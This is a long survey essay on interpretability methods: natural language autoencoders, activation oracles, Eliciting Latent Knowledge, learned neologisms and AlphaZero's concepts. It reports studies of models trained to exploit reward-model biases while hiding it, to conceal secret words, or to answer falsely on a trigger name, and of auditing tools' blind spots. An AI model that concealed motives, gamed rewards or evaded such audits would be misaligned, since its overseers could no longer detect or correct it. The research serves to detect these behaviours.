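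In the main stage, the reconstructor keeps learning from the verbalizer's texts. Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write texts that lead to small errors, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start. By the end, the FVE was between 0.6 and 0.8 for the three Claude models tested.

The implied criterion here is successful reconstruction. It is formal because anyone with the two trained parts can calculate the score. It resembles the condition of Gauderis and colleagues that one can recover what a part computes from its explanation. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that the objective does not require the text to be readable, or even to have a meaning related to the activation. In early runs without the warm start, some texts became garbled while the FVE rose. The warm start and the penalty make the finished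 system's texts readable.

A readable text could still carry a private code between the two parts. To test this, the researchers paraphrased the texts, shuffled their passages and translated them into French. The FVE fell only slightly, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the words' ordinary meaning.

### What the descriptions can do

The best evidence for the descriptions comes from tests other than reconstruction. When Claude Opus 4.6 completes a couplet whose first line ends in "grab it", it tends to end the second with "rabbit". The verbalizer's text already mentions a rabbit at the line break, before the model writes the second line. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in this text. They ran the original and edited texts through the reconstructor and added the difference between the two results to the model's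 activation. The model then rhymed with "mouse" or "house" about half the time. When they instead replaced the activation with the one rebuilt from the edited text, the rhyme did not change.

The edit contained the word "mouse", so it may only have made that word more likely. Another experiment avoids this problem. A user asks for a random odd number, but a line in the instructions rewards even ones. The model nearly always gives an even number and doesn't mention the reward. Changing "rewarded" to "penalized" in the description made odd answers more common than a random change to the activation did. The researchers conclude that the description captured a belief the model held before it chose a number. They also report that the model's behaviour is brittle and that they could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

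Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, prefer a weaker reading. The difference between the two rebuilt activations carries the content of the edit, so the model may react as it would to a prompt that says even numbers are penalized. The state could be a belief, a record of the instructions or a leaning towards certain outputs, and the model would respond the same way in each case. This reading seems right, but the description still correctly predicted how the model's behaviour would change, and a high FVE alone would not have shown that.

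The descriptions have also led researchers to facts they could check. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian or another language. The verbalizer's texts described the user as a Russian speaker well before the answer began, and in one case before any plausible cue. This suggested that some of the training data paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and researchers later found such data.

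Anthropic also ran an auditing contest. Researchers trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 on documents about an invented study that listed 52 biases in the systems that grade models' answers during training. They then taught it to exploit 47 of these biases, for instance by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An AI auditor had to discover the motive these behaviors shared. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), auditors without access to the training data succeeded in 12% to 15% of runs with an autoencoder and in less than 3% with only other tools.

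This is a large relative gain, but the auditors still failed at least 85% of the time. The autoencoder did not help them find significantly more of the individual quirks. The results also depended on the layer, since autoencoders trained on a later one produced descriptions of particular biases but not of the motive that connected them.

### How often the descriptions are false

Verbalizers also *confabulate*, making false statements that read like findings. For a passage about Korean historical records, the verbalizer named a chronicle that the passage does not mention. To measure how often this happens, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had a language model split the descriptions into claims and check each one against the input. For Opus 4.6, 64% of claims about a text's theme were correct, compared with 28% of claims that named an entity and 24% of claims about specific details. Most of the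 false claims were still related to the text. Claims that recurred at neighbouring positions were more often true, and Anthropic's researchers give these more weight.

All these rates are for claims about the input, which anyone can check against the input itself. A description may also make claims about what the model suspects or intends, and nobody knows how often those are false.

The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training. One might have expected it to fall, because when the researchers deleted single claims, losing a true one hurt reconstruction more than losing a false one, though the pattern was noisy.

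In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026) repeated the training on three open models and found that the share of claims the input did not support rose along with the FVE. They also examined four autoencoders that Anthropic had released for open models, and found that the input contradicted or failed to support 76% to 93% of the claims. Even so, the descriptions carried a lot of information. A language model that saw only the descriptions could pick the true continuation of the input from ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

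The 76% to 93% figures for unsupported claims may overstate the problem, because a true claim about the model's plans would count as unsupported if the input did not imply it. Another reason for caution is that a language model judged the claims. Neither point explains why the rate rose during training.

### A warm start on false statements

The warm start relies on Claude's guesses, so in 2026 researchers tested the autoencoder by giving it bad ones. They used Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, with Anthropic's released code, and kept the rest of the training the same.

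The researchers first added the sentence "Furthermore, I think that Carthage must be destroyed" to every guess. After the warm start, the verbalizer ended every description with it. Reinforcement learning removed the sentence completely within 100 of its roughly 780 steps. Next they asked Claude to write a love of Carthage into the guesses themselves. After 100 steps, 9% of descriptions mentioned Carthage, and after 200 steps, 0.6% did. The researchers think such remarks used up limited space without helping the reconstructor.

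In the most important experiment, the researchers asked Claude to write only falsehoods. For an advertisement for a workshop on Latin American textile art, Claude claimed that the craft came from 14th-century Portuguese fishing villages. The researchers then compared the resulting autoencoder with an ordinary one by having another Claude model judge, for 1,000 new texts, whether each claim in the descriptions was true of the text.

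| | Ordinary warm start | Warm start on falsehoods |
|---|---|---|
| FVE after the warm start | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| FVE at the end | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| Plausible claims after the warm start | 21% | 0.08% |
| Plausible claims at the end | 7.6% | 0.7% |

The two autoencoders ended up almost equally good at reconstruction, but one made about eleven times as many plausible claims as the other. Reinforcement learning made the false descriptions very slightly more plausible and the ordinary ones much less plausible.

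The researchers offer two explanations. One is that a few true words account for most of the reconstruction. Even when told to write falsehoods, Claude nearly always quoted the last word of the text correctly. Earlier work had found that the final paragraph of a description, which concerns that last word, matters far more for reconstruction than the rest. An autoencoder the researchers trained on final paragraphs alone reached an FVE of 0.67.

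The other explanation is that the falsehoods work as a code. If Claude tends to invent Portuguese villages whenever a text concerns Latin American crafts, the reconstructor can learn that such villages indicate that topic. This is similar to the problem shown by Sutter and colleagues' theorem, in which a powerful enough map can match an algorithm that the network does not use.

The study covers one small, fairly old model, trained on a fifth of the documents that Anthropic used. Even its ordinary autoencoder confabulated far more than the one for Opus 4.6, so the percentages may not carry over to larger models. The setup is also unrealistic, because no developer would choose to start from falsehoods. But these limits hardly affect the main conclusion, because one counterexample is enough to show that a high FVE does not guarantee true descriptions. Anthropic's results also support this conclusion.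 The Opus 4.6 autoencoder was the most truthful of the three but had the lowest FVE, 0.61, although scores for different models are not strictly comparable.

The Carthage experiments are less reassuring than they look, because reinforcement learning removed those remarks for not helping reconstruction, whether or not they were false. It would presumably also remove a true remark that applied equally to every activation.

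### Identifying an activation without describing it

Šekrst and Geld explain these results by distinguishing between identifying a state and describing what it does. Suppose a verbalizer writes that an activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that the model is deciding to soften bad news. The listed words may be enough for the reconstructor to find the activation. If so, the claim about softening bad news adds little to the reconstruction, and a false claim would score as well if its wording led the reconstructor to the same region. An experiment that changed the state and observed the output could distinguish the true claim from the false one.

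*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests this distinction on 40 conversations. A true account of an activation scored higher than accounts of other activations in all 320 comparisons. It scored higher than fluent versions of itself in which one, two or four claims were false only 56% to 64% of the time, where chance would give 50%. So a description can identify its activation almost perfectly, while its score is weak evidence of whether each claim in it is true.

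A finer test scores each claim separately. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) does this for 1,517 claims from an autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B, reversing each claim and measuring how much worse the reconstruction becomes. The test can reveal claims that the reconstructor does not use, but it cannot show that the others are true, because if the autoencoder encodes information in false claims, reversing one would also make the reconstruction worse.

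Lek and colleagues found a different weakness, which would remain even with a perfect reconstructor. Since all activations are rescaled to length 1 and the estimate has length 1 too, the smallest expected error for a text z is

2 − 2‖μ(z)‖,

where μ(z) is the average of all activations that z might describe. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west. A text that correctly says "east or west" rules out half the possibilities. But east and west average to zero, as do all four directions, so the expected error is 2 with or without the text. The verbalizer gets no reward for this true and useful information.

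Their alternative, Flow-NLA, also gives the reconstructor a copy of the activation with random noise added, and rewards texts that help it remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies between north and east, the text "east or west" is now enough to identify the activation as east. This reward reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims from 84% to 72% for Qwen, from 78% to 61% for Gemma, and from 81% to 73% for Apertus, while the descriptions stayed about as informative. The better objective helped, but most claims were still unfounded. Lek and colleagues acknowledge that their reward also favours whatever predicts the activation and may still encourage unsupported wording.

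### Does the information come from the activation?

Even a true description is of little use if it only repeats the input, which the researcher already has. In *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2026), Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues tested whether verbalizers report anything more. They call information *privileged* if one can get it by inspecting a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. They studied a verbalizer trained on LatentQA and an older method, Patchscopes, which inserts activations into a language model that has not been specially trained.

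Li and colleagues first used questions from earlier evaluations of verbalizers, such as which currency a country uses. On the open model Llama 3, the LatentQA verbalizer averaged 64% accuracy and Patchscopes 38%. An ordinary copy of the model that saw only the input text and the question also scored 64%. Li and colleagues then trained another model to recover the input text from the activations. Answers based on the recovered text were about as good as the LatentQA verbalizer's on most of the tasks. A verbalizer could therefore do well on these questions by recovering the input and answering from its own knowledge.

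To separate what the two models had learned, Li and colleagues invented people with made-up countries, foods and games, and trained the subject model on their biographies. The verbalizers had not been trained on these biographies, and both scored 0% on all six attributes. The researchers then reversed the roles, training the verbalizer on the biographies but not the subject model. A verbalizer that used only the activations should again have scored 0%. Instead, the two verbalizers gave the biographies' answers 12% to 50% of the time, attributing facts to the subject model that it had never learned.

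These experiments used models of about 8 billion parameters and did not include natural language autoencoders. Activation oracles also do better on another task. Torrielli and colleagues used models trained to give hints about one of 20 secret words without writing it. The four oracles identified the word in 17% to 65% of the samples. Without the activations, an oracle's input would be the same for every word, so it could be right at most 5% of the time. Verbalizers can therefore convey privileged information. Perhaps a word that a model is hinting at is easier to read from its activations than a fact stored in its weights.

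The work of Li and colleagues raises the question of whether the verbalizer in Anthropic's auditing contest named the invented Oxford study using information from the activation or from its own weights. The autoencoder started from a copy of the model with the planted motive, so, as Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge, its weights already contained some knowledge of the study. Either source helps the auditor, since the copy and the subject model learned from the same documents. To test whether the activation itself encoded the motive, one could run the same verbalizer on activations from a version of the model without the motive and count how often it still named the study.

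### Blind spots and misplaced confidence

A description can also mislead by leaving something out. In *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, Bersia and Gaintseva (2026) trained copies of the open model Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon". In the setting with the clearest results, an oracle trained on the original model's activations named the hidden word 94% of the time. Oracles trained on a model with a different hidden word named it 71% of the time, and oracles trained on a model with the same hidden word named it only 35% of the time. The researchers had expected an oracle trained on the "leaf" model to be especially good at finding "leaf".

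A linear classifier could still find the word in the oracle's own activations. Removing the effects of the oracle's training from layers 18 to 23 made the word much more likely to appear in its output. The oracle had apparently learned not to report a concept that was present throughout its training. Bersia and Gaintseva tested only one model family and five artificial secrets, and the differences were smaller in models trained to refuse questions about their secret.

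Natural language autoencoders could have a similar blind spot because of their loss function. If every activation is a sum c + h′, where c is constant, the reconstructor can learn to add c by itself, so mentioning c in the verbalizer's text would not reduce the loss. A motive that influenced the model in the same way on every input would be part of c. The auditors' occasional success shows that a verbalizer sometimes mentions a planted motive anyway, but the lack of a mention is poor evidence that the motive is absent.

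We can estimate the size of this problem from the auditing contest. Suppose an inspector thinks there is a 50% chance that a model has a hidden motive, and uses an auditor that finds such motives 15% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the auditor finds nothing, the probability falls only to 0.85/(0.85 + 1), or about 46%.

An oracle's stated confidence does not help identify which of its answers are right. Torrielli and colleagues asked four oracles to rate their confidence from 0 to 100, then scored how well the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The ratings scored between 0.40 and 0.53, and one oracle wrote "100" nearly every time. Asking the same question 20 times and counting how often the most common answer appeared worked better, scoring between 0.72 and 0.89.

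The best results came from giving the oracle the list of 20 possible words and comparing the probability it assigned to each. This method scored at least 0.92 and more than doubled the share of correct answers on two of the oracles, so the oracles held more information than their free answers revealed. But an auditor looking for an unknown motive can't use this method, because they have no list of possible answers.

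In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) improved the training data and let the oracle read more layers. They describe the gains in capability as marginal, though the oracles became noticeably more pleasant to use.

### What to add to reconstruction

Natural language autoencoders meet a formal criterion for how much information a text carries about an activation, and the fraction of variance explained (FVE) measures how well they meet it. Showing that the text also describes the activation accurately would require additional tests of its individual claims.

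Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model refuses an applicant, and the verbalizer outputs: "Applicant from the harbour district, missed a payment last year; the district points towards refusal." The bank can check the district and the payment against the application. If only a quarter of such details are correct, as with Opus 4.6, an inspector should not rely on any of them without checking.

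Testing the claim that the district points towards refusal requires an intervention. Šekrst and Geld use an earlier experiment as their standard, in which Claude Haiku 3.5 had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers found internal features that seemed to represent Texas, and when they replaced these with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento" instead of "Austin". The bank could test its claim with the kind of swap described earlier for missed payments, as long as it does not use the autoencoder to locate the district. If the claim is true, replacing the harbour district with another should make refusal less likely.

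The bank also needs to know where the verbalizer's information came from. It can give the application to an ordinary language model and ask for the likely reason for the refusal. If that model also gives the district as the reason, the description may be a guess based on the application. The bank can also train several autoencoders from different warm starts and keep only the claims on which they agree, since a claim that depends on Claude's guesses should vary from one autoencoder to another. To find out what the verbalizer omits, the bank can plant known rules in copies of its model and count how many appear in the verbalizer's descriptions.

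Some claims will remain hard to test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used their verbalizer to detect whether Opus 4.6 suspected it was being tested. They compared tests with real use, strengthened or weakened the model's internal signs of suspicion, and rewrote test questions to look more realistic. The verbalizer's reports of suspicion generally changed as predicted. Šekrst and Geld object that a state that merely registered artificial-looking prompts would have changed the same way. Anthropic advises researchers to confirm the verbalizer's descriptions by other methods, but there is usually no known answer to check them against for hidden goals and deception, which the tool is meant to catch.

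If the verbalizer were rewarded during training for passing these tests, and people judged its descriptions, it could learn to write what those people would believe. Even automatic tests would lose some of their value if used as rewards, as proxy tasks do when people optimize hard for them. Researchers should therefore keep at least some interventions and planted rules for evaluation only.

Such an evaluation would have to rely on samples, so it could not certify every description. An autoencoder generates about 500 tokens (words or word fragments) for each activation it describes, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues find it impractical to describe the activation at every position in a transcript longer than about ten thousand tokens.

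## What if a model uses concepts people have no words for?

A verbalizer can report only what its language can express. In the 2019 Quanta Magazine interview *A New Approach to Understanding How Machines Think*, Been Kim, who had co-written the 2017 call to formalize interpretability, described her method, TCAV, as a "translator for humans." TCAV starts from a concept the user already has. A doctor who wants to know whether a cancer classifier relies on "fused glands" collects about 20 images that show them. TCAV finds the direction in the network's activations that separates these images from random ones, then moves the activations for other images slightly in that direction. The score is the share of images for which this raises the predicted probability of cancer. If a random direction has the same effect, TCAV rejects the concept.

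The doctor can also test a concept that shouldn't matter, such as a bluish tint in the images, and a high score would reveal a flaw in the model. But TCAV can test only concepts that somebody thinks of. Kim saw this as an advantage, because medical experts usually already have their own hypotheses. It becomes a weakness if the model relies on something that no expert has a word for.

### The case for new words

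Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. They expect that humans lack many of a machine's concepts, and that concepts the two seem to share will differ on closer inspection. Their example is move 37, which the Go program AlphaGo played in its second game against the champion Lee Sedol in 2016. The move surprised top players, and the general idea behind it may have been new to every Go player. They conclude that researchers should coin words for such concepts, as English speakers coined "doomscroll".

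A new word can also keep people from assuming that a model's concept matches their own. In 2017 OpenAI reported what became known as the "sentiment neuron", whose activity tracked whether a text was positive or negative. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would call its concept "sentiment_M", as a reminder that it probably differs from what people mean by sentiment.

How much of M lies outside H is an empirical question. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports that many human chess concepts can be predicted accurately from the activations of AlphaZero, which learned only by playing against itself. So a machine can arrive at something close to human concepts without being taught them. But Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim argue that the gap will widen as machines outperform people, since by definition we don't yet know how to do what a superhuman system does.

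One could also object that English can describe any new concept at greater length. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim concede that this may be true, but think the descriptions would be too cumbersome. Without the word "house", for example, it would be hard to talk about houseboats and courthouses. This reply shows that people need short names for complicated things, which is a weaker claim than the one in their title, because existing words might still be able to express those things. The difference may not matter much to a reader who has too little time to use a very long description.

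Naming a concept does not explain it, however. Suppose the bank's network treats applicants with a certain combination of spending habits alike, and the bank calls them "type K". An applicant who is told she was refused for being type K has nothing to contest. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that people can refer to a concept without understanding it. They say a successful new word has to name something just beyond what its users already know, so that those users can learn it with help.

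### Training a word into a language model

A language model first converts each word or word fragment into a list of numbers, called its *embedding*. To add a new word w, researchers give it an embedding, usually copied from an unrelated word. They then collect training examples, each with a prompt x that contains w, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a w answer", a chosen response y_c that fits the intended meaning, and a rejected response y_r that doesn't. If w is to mean "one sentence long", y_c is a single sentence and y_r is the long answer the model would normally give. Gradient descent adjusts only the embedding of w, so the model behaves exactly as before when the word isn't used.

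Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, write the loss in a form that is easy to read. Let

r(y) = log p(y | x) − log p₀(y | x)

be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of response y. The loss is

L = −log σ(β[r(y_c) − r(y_r)]) − log σ(β r(y_c)),

where σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1 and β is a constant. The first term rewards the embedding for favouring the chosen response over the rejected one. The second prevents it from doing so merely by making both less likely.

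Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained three new words into Gemma, a small open model from Google. One replaced "ensure" in requests for answers of a given length, such as 600 to 1,000 words. Gemma never met these limits when asked in plain English but often did with the new word. Another word, for requesting variety, made Gemma's guesses much more varied when it guessed a number from 1 to 9. Without that word, Gemma nearly always picks 5 or 7, so even 100 guesses would find a randomly chosen number only about 20% of the time.

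Both words convey a human concept to the model. The third was meant to convey one of the model's concepts to people. Gemma wrote several answers to each question and scored them, and the researchers trained a word on the contrast between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers. When they asked for answers that were "extremely good" in this new sense, Gemma scored the results 3.8 out of 5 on average, compared with 3.2 when they asked for "extremely not good" ones. One of the "not good" answers was a refusal to give a recipe for tiramisu, and Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores. This is a real discovery about Gemma, but it can be stated in one sentence of ordinary English.

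Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025), in *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, then asked whether a model can explain its new words. They trained words for seven simple concepts, including flattery, refusal and wrong answers, and measured how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the behaviour in the training examples:

(score with the word − usual score) / (score of the examples − usual score).

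The average was 92%. They then asked the model questions such as what "w responses" are like, and had a stronger model condense the replies into a description. To check a description, they substituted it for the word in the prompt and measured the effect again. The descriptions averaged 83%, while the best single synonym for each concept averaged 39%.

Gemma offered "lack" as a synonym for the word that meant a single-sentence answer, though no person would have chosen it. When the researchers asked for "a lack answer", Gemma's average answer shrank from 42.9 sentences to 15.8. The same request cut the median answer of Gemini 2.5 Flash, a larger Google model, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt and colleagues call such terms *machine-only synonyms*.

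The substitution test therefore measures a description's effect on a model, which may differ from what the description means to a person. The results for wrong answers show the same problem with a longer description. The description was a request for random characters, cut-off sentences and misspellings, and it scored 127%, higher than the word itself at 103%. But a wrong answer can be spelled correctly, so a researcher who trusted the score would have had a poor idea of what the word had been trained to mean.

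The closest the experiments came to a concept without a name was a new word for answers that are more probable under Gemini than a reference answer. People have no ready description of what makes these answers more probable. The model produced such answers 67% of the time with the new word, compared with 28% when it saw five examples instead. So a model can use a word for something people can't easily describe, but someone still has to teach people what the word means.

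When English already has words for a concept, plain instructions may work as well as new words. Park and colleagues compared the two on another small model, Mistral 7B. They were about equal at producing short answers, with the new word scoring 95.5% and the plain instruction 94.8%. For answers suited to children, the new word scored 69% and the plain instruction 86%. When both new words were used in one prompt, the score for suitability to children fell to 23%. Hewitt and colleagues had more success combining their new words, but Park's result matters because the main reason to prefer words to other tools is that people can put them into sentences.

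### What four grandmasters learned from AlphaZero

People can also learn a concept from examples, without any word for it. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried this with AlphaZero, which plays chess at a superhuman level. AlphaZero chooses its moves with a neural network and a search through possible continuations. The researchers assumed that when it prefers one continuation to another, some concept accounts for the preference, and that this concept corresponds to a direction v in the network's activations. Let z⁺ₜ be the activation after t moves of the preferred continuation, and z⁻ₜ the activation after t moves of an inferior one. They looked for the v with the smallest total size of entries that satisfies

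v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ for every t,

where the product measures how far an activation points in the direction v. As in the lasso, keeping the total small sets most entries to zero. If the plan's purpose is to avoid something, the inequality is reversed.

To find advanced concepts, the researchers used only positions where two versions of AlphaZero of different strength chose different moves. They then tested whether each concept could be taught to an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. They trained this student on some of those positions, tested it on others, and compared it with a student trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts.

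The remaining concepts also had to be new. The researchers tried to rebuild each v from the activation patterns in AlphaZero's games, and again from those in human games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error, which removed another 27.1%. There was some reason to expect new concepts, because at one late layer, activations varied in 8,269 independent directions for positions from AlphaZero's games, compared with 7,857 for the same number of positions from human games. But the test measures novelty only against recorded human games as AlphaZero's network represents them, and a player may know an idea that rarely appears in games.

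Four of the world's best players took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's continuations for the same puzzles, and then solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move. Nobody told the players what the concepts were. Schut and colleagues' journal version (2025) gives the scores without names:

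| Player | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

The grandmasters' combined score rose from 25% to 47%. Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, but whole-number changes in this pattern imply a standard error of at least 0.32, so the evidence is weaker than the reported figure suggests. The study had no control group of grandmasters who studied random AlphaZero positions, although the researchers had used that comparison for the student network. They acknowledge that the examples may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves.

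In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to the natural square, e3. AlphaZero first moved it to g5 to provoke a pawn advance to h6, then retreated to e3. The advanced pawn exposes the black king, which makes a queen sacrifice work several moves later. On puzzles for this concept, the grandmaster improved from none out of four to two out of four. Schut and colleagues describe the concept as using tactics to exploit the opponent's weaknesses for long-term goals, but they warn that this description may not capture it fully and that a truly new concept may need a new term. The two correct answers are weak evidence that the grandmaster acquired the same concept, since many different ideas would lead to the same two moves.

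### The diamond and the camera

Chess players can at least check whether a recommended move is good. The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety non-profit, posed the problem of a question that people can easily state but whose answer they cannot check. In an example from Christiano, Cotra and Xu's *Eliciting latent knowledge* (2021), an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by operating machinery too complicated for people to follow. A *predictor* receives a planned sequence of actions and forecasts what the vault's camera will show. People approve the plan if the forecast video looks good.

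Some plans would let a thief take the diamond and place a picture of it in front of the camera, so the forecast video would look fine. But to forecast that video correctly, the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere in its computation. The problem is to extract the information that the diamond is gone.

The obvious approach is to train a second component, the *reporter*, to read the predictor's internal state and answer "Is the diamond in the vault?" People supply the correct answers for cases they can judge. This training could produce either of two very different reporters. A *direct translator* converts the predictor's representation of the vault into human terms. For example, if the predictor records what occupies each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault. A *human simulator* predicts what a person would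 conclude from watching the video.

| What happens | What the video shows | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody enters (training case) | Diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A clumsy theft (training case) | Empty pedestal | No | No |
| A theft hidden by a picture (later case) | Diamond | No | Yes |

Both reporters have zero error on the training cases, so the training data cannot determine which one gradient descent will produce. More data of the same kind would not help, because the two agree wherever people judge correctly. If someone watched the video of the hidden theft and mistakenly labelled it "yes", training would favour the simulator, because it reproduces the mistake.

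The same example exposes a weakness in the commuting square, which requires a model's translated output to match what the user would conclude from the translated input. Suppose the model is the reporter and the user sees the input as a video. The human simulator passes for every input because it gives the user's own conclusion. The direct translator fails in the third row, where its answer would be most useful. A criterion based on agreement with the user therefore has to specify how much the user is assumed to have seen.

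### Attempts since 2021

The Alignment Research Center's *Prizes for ELK proposals* invited outsiders to suggest solutions. The organization said that for every training strategy it had thought of, it could describe a case in which the model would give a clearly wrong answer despite having the knowledge to answer correctly. Its later *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* tries to avoid translation. It aims to distinguish cases in which the model predicts that the diamond will stay from cases in which it predicts only that a diamond will appear to be there, by detecting when the prediction is produced in an unusual way. This would not require a word for the tampering, though a harmless change in the vault's routine might also look unusual.

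In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) trained language models to make systematic errors whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They trained linear probes to recover the right answer from the models' activations and scored each probe by AUROC, the chance that it rates a random true answer above a random false one. The best probe recovered 89% of the gap in AUROC between truthful and untruthful contexts, and 75% on questions harder than those in its training data. A detector of unusual computation flagged untruthful behaviour with an AUROC of 0.95.

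These are good results, and moving from easy to harder questions resembles moving from clumsy to hidden thefts. But to score the probes, the researchers also had to know the answers to the hard questions, so a probe that tracked what well-informed people believe would have scored equally well. *MechELK* (2026), which looks for latent knowledge with sparse autoencoders, has the same limitation because it measures accuracy as the share of answers that match a known truth.

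*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes changing the training instead. During training, developers tell the model how good its evaluator is, varying the quality from weak to strong. In deployment, they ask for the behaviour suited to an ideal evaluator. They hope the model will extend the pattern to an evaluator better than any in its training. The model might do this by reporting what it has learned, but it might instead report what an extremely careful person would believe, and the training examples could fit both.

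### Quine, Davidson and what a model believes

Philosophers asked how anyone can know that a translation is right long before language models existed. In *Word and Object* (1960), W. V. Quine imagined a linguist who hears a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" as a rabbit runs past. The word might mean "rabbit", but it might also mean "undetached rabbit parts", since the two are always present together. If the linguist adjusts the translations of other words to match, both translations fit everything the speaker will ever say. Quine concluded that there is no fact about which is correct.

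The diamond problem looks similar, but it differs because somebody could go into the vault and find out whether the diamond is there. "The diamond is there" and "the diamond appears to be there" agree on the training cases but lead to different predictions about what that person would find. Choosing between "rabbit" and "undetached rabbit parts" changes no prediction. So a criterion of interpretability can allow Quine's kind of ambiguity, as long as it rules out translations that differ about something a user may need to know.

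Donald Davidson added that the linguist has to work out what the speaker means and what the speaker believes at the same time, because what people say depends on both. The linguist can do this by applying Davidson's *principle of charity*, which means assuming that the speaker's beliefs are mostly true and consistent by the linguist's own standards.

David Chalmers takes up this tradition in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). He argues that researchers should try to identify a system's *propositional attitudes*, such as the belief or desire that it is hot outside. Finding a concept is not enough to identify an attitude. If a direction for "diamond" is active in the guard's network, the system may represent the diamond as present, as missing, or as something to protect. Chalmers challenges researchers to achieve *thought logging* by building a tool that records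 all of a system's relevant attitudes over time. The right answer about the vault would be one entry in that log.

Existing methods fall short of this. A probe can test for a proposition only if someone has chosen it in advance, sparse autoencoders mostly find concepts rather than propositions, and a model's written reasoning may not match its computation. Chalmers therefore also considers Davidson's kind of interpretation, but starting from facts about the system's computation and environment, whereas Davidson's linguist had only a speaker's behaviour and surroundings.

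That change matters because charity towards a model's outputs can mislead. Mallen and colleagues trained models that give false answers when "Bob" appears. A charitable reader would either credit these models with the wrong beliefs or decide that their words have changed meaning. The principle of charity also favours familiar concepts. AlphaZero's detour with the bishop looks like a wasted move by ordinary chess standards, and an interpreter who assumed that AlphaZero agrees with grandmasters would have missed the idea behind it.

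### Does access to the activations settle the meaning?

A natural reply to Quine is that researchers are in a much better position than his linguist. They can read every number in a network, run it on any input as often as they like, and change its activations to see what happens. This does eliminate many translations. Schut and colleagues pushed AlphaZero's activations in the directions they had found for known strategic themes, using

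z̃ = (1 − α)z + αβ(‖z‖/‖v‖)v,

where z is the original activation and α and β set the size of the push. The network could then solve more puzzles on those themes, especially for the directions that had best identified the theme in new positions. A direction that merely happened to correlate with the theme would not be expected to do this. They ran this test with themes that chess players had already named, so it supports the method more than any of the new concepts.

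In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) studied directions in language models that predict whether a sentence is true, which other researchers had described as the models' beliefs. When they moved a premise along such a direction, conclusions that depended on that premise moved too, so the direction plays a part in the model's inferences. But a sentence's position also shifted when the researchers added context that should not have affected its truth, which suggests that "true" is only an approximate translation of what the direction represents.

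Quine would not have been persuaded by the reply, since he held that even all the physical facts about a speaker would not determine the translation. The theorem of Sutter and colleagues partly supports him, because even researchers with complete access to a network can match it to almost any algorithm unless they limit the translations they accept.

Suppose researchers find a direction in the vault predictor's activations that separates the training cases. It may represent whether the diamond is present or whether it is visible on camera. If the predictor also forecasts the reading of a scale under the pedestal, they can look for a change in the activations that alters the forecast weight but not the forecast video. If this change also flips the reporter's answer, the reporter is not just simulating someone who watches the video. It may still be simulating someone who watches the video and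 reads the scale, in which case it would answer wrongly if a thief left a glass copy of the right weight. To distinguish it from a reporter that tracks whether the diamond is present, the researchers would need some cases in which a jeweller had examined the stone.

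## Can an explanation be formal without a human reader?

If a network depends on concepts that nobody can follow, a complete explanation of it may be unreadable. Some researchers accept this and no longer require that a person understand the explanation. They still want a formal criterion, but it would test whether a computer can use the explanation to prove or estimate something about the model.

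### The trace of a computation

This position needs a definition of "explanation" that does not mention understanding. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, provide most of such a definition, though they want explanations that people can understand. They define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations that meet four conditions. An explanation must be *model-level*, meaning it concerns the network rather than a larger system, such as a chatbot with a search tool. It must be *ontic*, referring to things that exist in the network rather than to convenient fictions. It must also be *causal-mechanistic*, leading from cause to effect without gaps, and *falsifiable*.

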